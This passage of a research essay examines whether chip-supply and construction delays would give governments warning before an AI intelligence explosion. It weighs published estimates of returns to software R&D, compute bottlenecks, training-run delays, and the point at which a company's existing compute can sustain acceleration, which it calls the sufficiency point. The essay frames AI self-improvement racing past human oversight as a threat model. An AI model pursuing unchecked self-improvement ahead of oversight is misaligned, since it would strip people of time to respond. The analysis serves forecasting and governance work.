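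- During 2028 new data centres open. They help only if there are chips to fill them.
- From about 2029 the world gets more chips than it had planned for, as machines ordered in January 2027 reach full output in existing halls.
- Between 2030 and 2032 factories begun in January 2027 reach full production.
- A manufacturing process started from scratch that month would reach volume between 2032 and 2034.

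Some of these steps run at the same time. If a company starts a two-year building, a three-year power supply and a six-month chip order on the same day, it waits three years. If it starts each one only when the last is finished, it waits five and a half. When steps run at the same time, the longest necessary one determines the wait, so an important part of managing the project is starting that step early.

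At the growth rates above, a company would take roughly two to three years to get ten times its current compute and about three to six years to get a hundred times, assuming the chip industry can keep up with the spending. A doubling would take less than a year at 2.2-fold annual growth. The wait in a compute-bound takeoff could therefore last from months to many years, depending on how much more compute the next advance needs.

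### What haste can shorten

People build faster when they are in a hurry. In the best-known example, Elon Musk's AI company xAI built the Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, in 122 days. Epoch AI put the typical time for a project of that scale at about two years, roughly six times as long. If every step could shrink that much, a new chip factory would take eight to ten months, and the first premise would be in serious doubt.

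But xAI saved time on particular steps. After trying to work with Oracle's cloud business, it decided that it could move faster by acquiring the chips itself. It moved into a disused factory in Memphis, which spared it most of the construction, and ran mobile gas turbines while it waited for more grid power. These steps got chips switched on sooner but did not increase the number of chips produced.

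xAI could get so many chips because its order was small compared with production. TSMC made between one and two million H100s in 2024, so 100,000 was 5 to 10% of a year's output. Ten companies that copied xAI at the same moment would have needed at least half of it. One company in a hurry can therefore add a lot of compute within months if it can get the chips, but an industry in a hurry soon needs more factories.

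TSMC has been trying to hurry those as well. Wei said in April that the company was pulling in all the equipment it could. By October it had moved the planned start of volume production at its second Arizona factory from the second half of 2027 to the third quarter of that year, a gain of three months at most. A government might save more time with an emergency programme that started permits before funding arrived and gave chip factories priority for scarce machines. Epoch AI notes that there is little evidence on how much time extra spending saves. AI could eventually speed up construction too, but only after it was in use in the factories.

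Musk is now trying to make chips himself, through a project called Terafab. When an analyst asked about it in April 2026, Wei repeated that a factory takes two to three years to build and one to two more to ramp up. By October TSMC was discussing using some of Terafab's capacity, on the condition that TSMC ran the factory. Terafab will be a better test than Colossus of how much rushing can shorten the slowest steps, but it has no results yet.

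## How fast AI could improve through software alone

The second premise of the hardware-delay argument is that a takeoff needs new hardware. If it doesn't, long lead times won't delay it. We can test this premise by imagining a company that has handed all its AI research to AI and then receives no more chips. Better software lets the company run more AI researchers on the chips it has, which speeds up progress. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Progress accelerates or fades depending on which effect is stronger.

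### The growth equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research effort turns into technological progress. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI software:

growth rate of A = θ × E<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

Here A is software efficiency, the research labour that AI supplies per unit of compute. E is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

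The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 2<sup>0.6</sup> ≈ 1.52 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency improves. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency divides the same researchers' rate of progress by 2<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 1.41.

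While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E equals A multiplied by the compute that runs the AI researchers. If that compute is fixed, E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A ∝ A<sup>λ − β</sup>

Economists usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, called the "returns to research effort". Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because every improvement raises the growth rate. It stays exponential if r is exactly 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The ratio is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

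Suppose β is 0.5 and r is 1.2, so that λ is 0.6. After the first doubling of efficiency, the company has twice as many AI researchers, which makes progress 1.52 times as fast, while harder ideas make it 1.41 times slower. The net gain is about 7%, so the second doubling takes 2<sup>−0.1</sup> ≈ 0.933 times as long as the first. The third takes 0.933 times as long as the second, and so on. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient, and together they take

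1 + 0.933 + 0.933<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.933<sup>9</sup> ≈ 7.5

times as long as the first one. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.072 times as long as the one before, and ten of them take about 13.9 times as long as the first.

If the first doubling takes a month, the company needs about 7.5 months to make its software a thousand times as efficient in the accelerating case, and 14 months in the decelerating one. A very large data centre takes two to three years to open after it is ordered, so even in the decelerating case the company could reach the thousandfold gain before a data centre it ordered on the first day had opened.

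The length of the first doubling can therefore matter more for warning time than whether r is above 1. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take almost four years in the accelerating case and almost seven in the decelerating one.

If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes one month, the equation gives infinitely many doublings by month 15. Software must have some limit, so the equation can at best describe the period before that limit starts to slow progress.

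### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort over periods when both grew steadily.

The cleanest data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI converted those gains into equivalent increases in computing time, and measured effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. Its estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could still be above 1.

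Epoch AI had much less data for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software. In each field it had only a single average growth rate for efficiency, and it estimated effort by counting the people who had published relevant papers. All four median estimates were above 1, but none significantly so. Some of the data also measured the wrong kind of efficiency. The computer vision data measure how efficiently models are trained, but the equation requires a measure of how efficiently they run.

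Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added an estimate for language models, again based on counts of papers. They acknowledge that such data are poor. A count of language papers misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. Counting company staff instead leaves out academics. If academic research grew more slowly than the companies did, this omission makes total effort seem to have grown faster than it did, and the estimate of r is too low.

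The equation may be wrong too. Jones wrote it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but a takeoff would multiply research effort many times over within a few years. The equation also puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. It implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, but real experiments take time to finish.

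Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, has the most elaborate estimate. They started from Epoch AI's computer vision data and adjusted the result five times.

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision: doublings of training efficiency per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces smarter AI, which is worth more than extra copies (× 2) | 2.8 |
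| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and other gains after training (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines to invent new methods for (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Ideas become harder to find by 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

Most of these adjustments are judgement calls, and the final estimate is sensitive to them. If smarter AI were worth no more than extra copies, the doubling in the second row would disappear and the estimate would be about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden ran a check that counted only efficiency gains in running models and got an r of 1 to 2, but they left out the three downward adjustments, which would bring this result below 1 as well. To reflect the uncertainty, they use a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6.

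*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) comes closer to measuring the right thing. Its main evidence is the fall in the compute needed to run a model that reaches a given score on a test of graduate-level science, inferred from the prices of openly available models. Together with three estimates of training efficiency, this fall implies that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. The number of staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, and the two growth rates give an r of 1.07.

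| Source | Central estimate of r | Range | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Eth and Davidson | None | 1 to 4 | Several fields |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision, adjusted |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Language models and laboratory staff |

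Several of these estimates share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. They also don't all measure the same quantity. Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate modestly, from 4 to 3, to account for the fixed supply of experiment compute. Ho and Whitfill think the simplest way to account for it would be to divide r by three, which would put all their central estimates below 1.

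Most of this work assumes that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli models the earlier stage, when people still do some of the tasks, and finds that acceleration can sustain itself only if two conditions hold. AI must become more efficient quickly enough at the tasks it can already do, which is the condition on r. It must also take over new tasks quickly enough, or the work left to people will hold back everything else. Taking over tasks is not enough by itself, because it spreads the same chips over more work.

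The second condition looks easier to meet. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. The resulting return is 3.45, above the threshold of 1, but the range of 0.60 to 8.22 extends below it.

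Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of a software-only takeoff, because the simulations only reflect the spread of published evidence. The result depended heavily on how fast efficiency is growing. Acceleration became self-sustaining in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. AI companies could narrow this uncertainty considerably by publishing better figures on efficiency.

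### How much progress could fit into a year

The value of r does not determine how fast progress is when the feedback loop starts, so Davidson and Houlden simulated the whole process. In their scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Its compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check for safety or legal problems.

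Davidson and Houlden then had to estimate how much faster software would improve at first. They drew partly on another paper's survey of five AI researchers, who guessed that AI progress as a whole would become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average guess of 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and compute have each supplied half of recent progress, so for software alone to make overall progress 5 times as fast, software must improve 10 times as fast.

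They also made a simple economic calculation, in which having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.8 and having researchers think 30 times as fast multiplies it by about 5.5. Faster thinking helps more because it avoids the duplicated work that comes with adding researchers. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast.

Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, because they expected weaker AI systems to have already found many of the easy improvements. This may have begun. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026) cites METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI.

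The simulation has two important inputs besides r. One is how strongly returns diminish when more AI researchers work in parallel. The other is the distance to the limits of software, which Davidson and Houlden put at 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates, though they call it a massive uncertainty. They assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches those limits.

They drew values for all these inputs at random, many times over, and obtained these rough probabilities:

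| Progress at recent rates | Fits into one year | Fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years | 20% | 10% |

About three years passed between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. In this scenario, the company would make a comparable advance starting from AI that already matched its own researchers.

The feedback loop has little effect on the one-year forecasts. If software supplied half of past progress, it would have to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one year by itself, and 20 times as fast to produce ten. If there were no feedback and software kept its initial speed-up, drawn from the same range of 2 to 32, it would reach the three-year mark in about 60% of cases and the ten-year mark in about 17%, which is almost the same as the forecast. Over a year, the simulations that accelerate and those that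 slow down seem to roughly cancel out.

Feedback matters far more over four months. For ten years of progress to happen in that time, software would have to improve 60 times as fast on average. That is well above the largest initial speed-up, so progress must have accelerated sharply in every simulation where this happened.

The 60% figure is therefore mainly a judgement about what happens when AI takes over research, and much of the evidence for it is what a few researchers expect. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. When they modelled AI taking over research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to about 32%, probably because they also chose more favourable values for r and for the limits.

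Chan and colleagues calculated that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed AI development, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. On that path, governments would have the most time to react near the beginning, when the evidence of acceleration is weakest.

### Training time

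The growth equation assumes that every improvement immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. A way to run an existing model with less compute can do this, but a better model design requires a new training run first, which Chan and colleagues note can take three months or more. Because software-only progress doesn't wait for new chips, training may be the longest remaining delay.

The table shows how much training delays could affect the number of months the company needs to discover ten doublings of efficiency, with β at 0.5 as before. This simple calculation assumes that improvements reach the AI researchers only through newly trained models, that each training run begins when the last one ends, and that each run uses only the methods known when it began. The length given for the first doubling is how long it would take without any training delay.

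| Length of a training run | First doubling 1 month, r = 0.8 | First doubling 1 month, r = 1.2 | First doubling 11 days, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 14 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 1 month | 17.5 | 12 | 6.5 |
| 3 months | 23 | 18 | 10.5 |

Training time matters most when research is fastest. The 11-day case roughly matches Davidson and Houlden's median, since they assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that automation makes it improve eight times as fast. In that case, three-month training runs more than triple the time the ten doublings take.

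Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, reaches similar results with a different model. He calculated the time until capabilities become infinite, which stands in for whatever limit they would really reach. In one typical case this took 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it, if the first training run lasted 100 days. He concluded that a software-only takeoff would probably take at least 10 months unless training runs had become shorter beforehand or improvements made after training were large. The note is rough, and for day 200, for instance, its table shows a 13-fold rise in effective training compute while its text gives a 100-fold rise.

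A company can use more efficient training methods to shorten its training runs instead of training better models. If its methods become twice as efficient, it can train an equally capable model with half the compute, in about half the time. Two such doublings would cut a three-month run to about three weeks. This works only if the company can still spread the training across all its chips.

Davidson estimates that software normally has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If the company uses one more doubling to shorten its training runs, it needs six, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer. The delay is much smaller than in his 100-day example because the company shortens its runs gradually as research speeds up. In the 100-day example, full automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes over three months. The delay from training therefore depends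 partly on how abruptly AI takes over research. In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, letting training times adjust gradually barely changed the one-year forecasts.

Improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and better tools, could avoid much of the wait. If most progress came from them, the times would be close to those in the table's first row. But some of them, such as better scaffolding, may soon stop producing gains. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would delay progress, and they think it is unclear how far post-training improvements could go.

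The remaining warning time is therefore probably months. Suppose the point of no return comes ten doublings after AI takes over a company's research, and outsiders learn of the takeover on the first day. If most improvements need a new model and r is 1.2, outsiders have between about 6 and 18 months. If few improvements need a new model, they might have as little as three months. Even the slowest case in the table, at 23 months, ends before most very large data centres could open.

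Ten doublings is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much progress would be enough. Outsiders could also lose much of this time if they learn late that AI has taken over the research. Once a company starts training the model that will reach that threshold, the remaining warning is at most the length of the training run. If the company has cut its runs from three months to one, that is at most a month.

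## Whether existing computing power is enough

In the growth equation, research effort rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers. But researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company's AI researchers multiply a thousandfold while its chips stay the same, there are a thousand times as many ideas to test on the same chips. If that holds back progress, the company needs more hardware, and the delays in building it give warning after all.

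Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), presents the objection as an exchange between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic says that plentiful AI labour can make experiments less wasteful, but only up to a limit. The believer replies that progress could stay very fast even at that limit. The sceptic answers that ideas keep getting harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments, and progress must slow if the stock of chips is fixed.

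### A ceiling on research speed

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For AI research it gives

F = [αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour. All three equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, describes how much compute matters relative to labour.

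The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company minimising its costs raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. When σ is 0, the two work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. Research needs both when σ is below 1, but when σ is above 1, either could in principle do the job without the other.

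If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With unlimited labour that term vanishes, and F approaches α<sup>1/ρ</sup>K. For equal weights (α = ½) and today's compute (K = 1), the ceiling is

2<sup>−1/ρ</sup> = 2<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

The table also covers a case with 900 times today's research labour, the amount in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, assuming the pace of software progress is proportional to F. The last column gives the time needed, at that pace, for six years' worth of software gains. If software supplies half of all AI progress, those gains equal about three years of overall progress.

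| σ | Ceiling on pace | Pace with 900 times the labour | Time for six years of software gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 3 years |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 3.7 times | 19 months |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 10 times | 7 months |
| 1 | None | 30 times | 2.4 months |

These times are too short because they ignore the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Even so, at σ = 0.5 a very large data centre ordered on the first day would probably open before the company had made the gains. At σ = 0.83 the company would have made the gains long before the data centre opened.

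Davidson reports that estimates from other parts of the economy correspond to values of σ between about 0.45 and 0.87. Researchers at Epoch AI had used 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of 5 or 6.

Equal weights are a convenient assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company spends efficiently, an input's weight at the starting point equals its share of spending. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute has the remaining weight of two-thirds, the three ceilings fall to 1.5, 2.25 and 7.6. At σ = 0.83, this change in weight lowers the ceiling fourfold, although Davidson treats the weight as less important than σ.

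Scarce compute also makes it harder for progress to keep accelerating. At σ = 1, progress accelerates only if r, the return to research effort, multiplied by labour's weight exceeds 1. Ho and Whitfill suggest dividing r by three, which is equivalent to giving labour a weight of one-third. Below σ = 1, labour matters less as it becomes more plentiful. At σ = 0.83, with equal weights and 900 times the labour, acceleration would require an r of about 5, which is higher than Davidson and Houlden's figure of 4 before they allowed for experiments. With a lower r, progress would jump to ten times its old pace and then slow down.

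### Opposite estimates from one set of data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They used 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The data start in 2016 for OpenAI, 2014 for DeepMind, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek, and all run to 2024.

Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. Whitfill and Wu asked how far companies responded by using more compute per employee, and fitted the equation

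ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/c) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w the average wage and c the price of compute. The slope of the line is σ. They took headcounts from a business database and compute prices from chip rental rates. For wages they used company accounts where they could, and job advertisements and salary websites elsewhere.

In this baseline version, σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As compute became cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research spending rose, as one would expect if compute can replace researchers. If so, a shortage of chips would not stop a software-only takeoff, and the condition for acceleration would still be that r exceeds 1.

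Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, so that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Researchers then need a number of near-frontier experiments, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. Because the largest models grew so quickly, the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as if they could not do without it. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

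At σ = 0 the ceiling is 1, so extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that for any σ below 1, growth can be explosive with fixed compute only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider that condition fairly implausible, because it would let human researchers cause an explosion by themselves.

The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu started from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which suggests a very different ratio. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the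 estimate of σ, but a change in the true ratio over time would.

The near-zero estimate is especially doubtful. With a fixed ratio, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. The second regression also uses training compute to explain research compute per employee, which Whitfill and Wu calculated from training compute, so it is not surprising that the regression accounts for 98% of the variation.

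The baseline has better data, but if it were correctly specified, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed σ so much. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. Comparing the two versions is still useful because they differ on whether a worthwhile experiment must grow as the largest models grow.

### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

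Davidson's most important reply to the objection is that the experiments researchers need take less computing power as software improves. When software efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many tests on models of a given capability, so neither input is fixed any longer. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles F whatever σ is, so the condition for acceleration is again that r is above 1.

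This reply fails if experiments must stay close to frontier scale, because better software then makes the frontier model more capable without increasing the number of tests the same chips can run. Davidson answers that researchers might learn to predict large-scale results from ever smaller tests. He also points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total stock of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. That history is good evidence against a σ of zero but weaker evidence against 0.7, because the number of researchers grew enormously over the same decade and could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

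AI researchers could also get more from their experiments by stopping unpromising runs early, removing waste throughout the code and thinking longer about which idea to try. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight human AI researchers guessed that progress would become about six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best instead of its median. Economic estimates of σ measure the effect of a firm adding workers, not of its workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. Most also come from manufacturing, where a firm can't learn how to run a factory by building one at a thousandth of the size.

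These estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas a takeoff could change it by a factor of thousands. σ seems to be closer to 1 over long periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to redesign production around whichever input has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, because they would presumably have to test the new way of working too.

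His most extreme example is less convincing. He says that with unlimited AI labour, AIs could work through a neural network's arithmetic in their own reasoning, replacing the computer that runs the experiment. But the AIs also run on chips, so this would still use compute.

Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible and is doubtful about ceilings below 30, partly because of conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. He therefore puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. He says the choice within this range makes little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. But with 900 times the labour, progress at σ = 0.83 is a third as fast as at σ = 1, so work that takes ten weeks at σ = 1 would take seven months at σ = 0.83. That difference matters to someone trying to prepare.

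He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. This demanding definition requires nearly 17 doublings. A company that achieved only ten would not meet it but might still be dangerous.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Many of the past decade's software gains depended on growing compute, although Davidson's appeal to that decade assumes they did not. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reviews methods whose advantage over older ones grows with the size of the training run. The Transformer is the best-known case. The Chinchilla rule, which changed how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text, makes almost no difference at 10<sup>20</sup> operations but cuts the compute needed for the largest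 runs by a factor of ten or more. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word, also seem to gain more as compute grows. The size of that effect is uncertain, since one study estimates a sevenfold saving at 10<sup>22</sup> operations and another a twentyfold saving at 10<sup>20</sup>.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much such methods contributed. Training efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew. If training runs had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, the same methods would have raised it only 155-fold, doubling it every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of that smaller gain would have come from the Transformer.

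Calculating r from the slower rate reduces it by almost half. Davidson and Houlden had already made nearly the same correction for the lack of larger machines, but the correction could be larger. Tadepalli notes that, of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for between 2012 and 2023, only a factor of about 2.6, or about 9% a year, was independent of scale. If that were the only software progress available on fixed compute, his method would give an r of about 0.1. He averages it with three much higher estimates.

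Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show how this would bring back the need for hardware:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stops at 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving A further does not increase capability. AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms, but the company would have to wait for more chips to benefit from them.

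Scale can also affect whether anyone discovers a method. The evidence on how much compute discovery takes is mixed, although a University of Chicago team argued on Epoch AI's website that the largest past advances took a lot to develop and validate. The Transformer already had a clear advantage at 10<sup>15</sup> operations, or about ten seconds on a single A100 chip, so a small test would have revealed the advantage, though not how valuable it would become. A small-scale comparison of the Chinchilla rule with its predecessor would have shown hardly any difference.

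Past progress may also be a poor guide to what researchers would find with fixed compute. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would benefit from it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI researchers who expected no new chips would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

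Forethought adds that scale dependence could make a software-only takeoff more likely. If each increase in compute makes new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, a company that has just expanded its compute might have many left to find. How much software could improve without new chips would then depend on how many chips the company had when the takeoff began.

All this evidence concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from a later stage, in which the model practises on tasks whose answers a program can check. Small models seem to benefit much less from that practice, but nobody has published measurements of how the gain changes with compute.

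### How strong the feedback loop is now

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and uses all its chips to run AI researchers. Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of the simulations, but this result doesn't account for a possible shortage of experiments. If such a shortage exists, the share should be lower.

The model does have a similar ceiling, set by human labour. With Tadepalli's central σ of 0.61, AI that can do half of all research tasks can raise research output to at most 5.9 times what people would produce alone, however much compute it has. If AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times. This ceiling rises as AI learns to do more of the work, whereas one set by experiments would rise only if experiments needed less compute or chips became more plentiful.

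Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They estimate that doubling research effort yields about one doubling of efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain is enough to double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

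They compare this with Anthropic's experience. Its Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and engineers at the company reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers' productivity is only one part of research effort.

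But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the effect has been growing, so the calculation is better evidence about 2025 than about the end of 2026. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine of those 16 points, the loop would already have been at the threshold.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His essay draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model, so the two results are not independent. Most of the gap between them could come from different estimates of how much AI helps. Technical workers in a METR survey reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those figures, the same calculation gives 2 to 4% per point, and the loop falls short by a factor of roughly 3.5 to 7.

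In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises Naam's other arguments. According to Naam, AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, and each gain in capability brings a smaller speed-up than the last, so faster progress takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

Later evidence has weakened the last of these most, since METR concluded in November that AI was probably responsible for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. Diminishing returns don't settle the question either, because the growth equation already accounts for them.

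On automation, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics and competitive programming, where AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. In all three, he says, an AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he grants that today's models are less productive because they lack some basic ability to learn. The comparison with mathematics is further weakened because checking a proof takes little computing power, whereas checking a new way to train models means training some models. Patel's argument is therefore stronger for improvements that show up in small tests than for those that show up only in large ones.

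One experiment supports the sceptics. METR let AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, and the experiment does not show whether they ran short of ideas or lacked some skill that the next model will have.

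### The sufficiency point

A developer reaches the **sufficiency point** when the compute it already has can sustain acceleration. Until then, it has to wait for new chips, which may give other people time to respond. After that point, new chips take just as long to arrive, but the acceleration no longer depends on them.

Suppose a company would need a million chips to test ideas fast enough for acceleration to continue. It has 400,000, and a data centre with the rest will open in 24 months. Outsiders who know this expect two years' warning. In month 3, the company's researchers find a way to predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones, and the requirement falls to 350,000 chips. Acceleration can now begin 21 months before the data centre opens. A government that blocked the data centre would reduce what the company could do later, but it would not stop the acceleration.

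A company can also reach this point by adding compute. If its compute triples every year, a company with a tenth of what it needs will have enough in about two years, even if its testing methods never improve. This assumes the requirement stays fixed. If experiments must grow with the largest models to be worthwhile, the requirement will rise along with the company's compute, and the company may never have enough.

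Existing compute may sustain acceleration for a few doublings but run out before AI reaches the point of no return. The need for more hardware would then delay the most dangerous stage, and building that hardware could still give warning. But a company might also reach the point of no return without sustained acceleration, as in Ord's example. The sufficiency point is therefore a guide to when hardware stops providing reliable warning, and a cautious government would assume this could happen somewhat earlier.

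Outsiders could not identify the date from the figures available now. They would need to know how much compute a company devotes to experiments and to running AI researchers, and how much each contributes. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what laboratories spend on running AI for research. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, argues for publishing such data.

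The companies could learn more than outsiders. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. The experiment would be cheaper with AI labour. A still cheaper method is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. But these methods would measure σ only near today's mix of labour and compute, and a takeoff might involve a thousand times as much labour.

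A company could also freeze one division's compute for several months and see whether its AI researchers kept getting faster. That would be a more direct test, but it could miss algorithms that help only when the company uses all its chips at once.

Otherwise people would have to recognise acceleration after it had begun. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, the third doubling of software efficiency takes only 13% less time than the first, a difference too small for outside estimates to detect. The fifth takes 24% less, which the company's own staff might notice. If the first doubling took a month and training caused no delays, the tenth would be complete about three months after the fifth.

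## Evidence from Anthropic's speed-up in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's models have improved faster since late 2025 than before. If this required unusually fast growth in compute, it supports the second premise of the hardware-delay argument, that acceleration requires added compute. If the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers write better software, the premise looks weaker.

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and how much Anthropic's staff used AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

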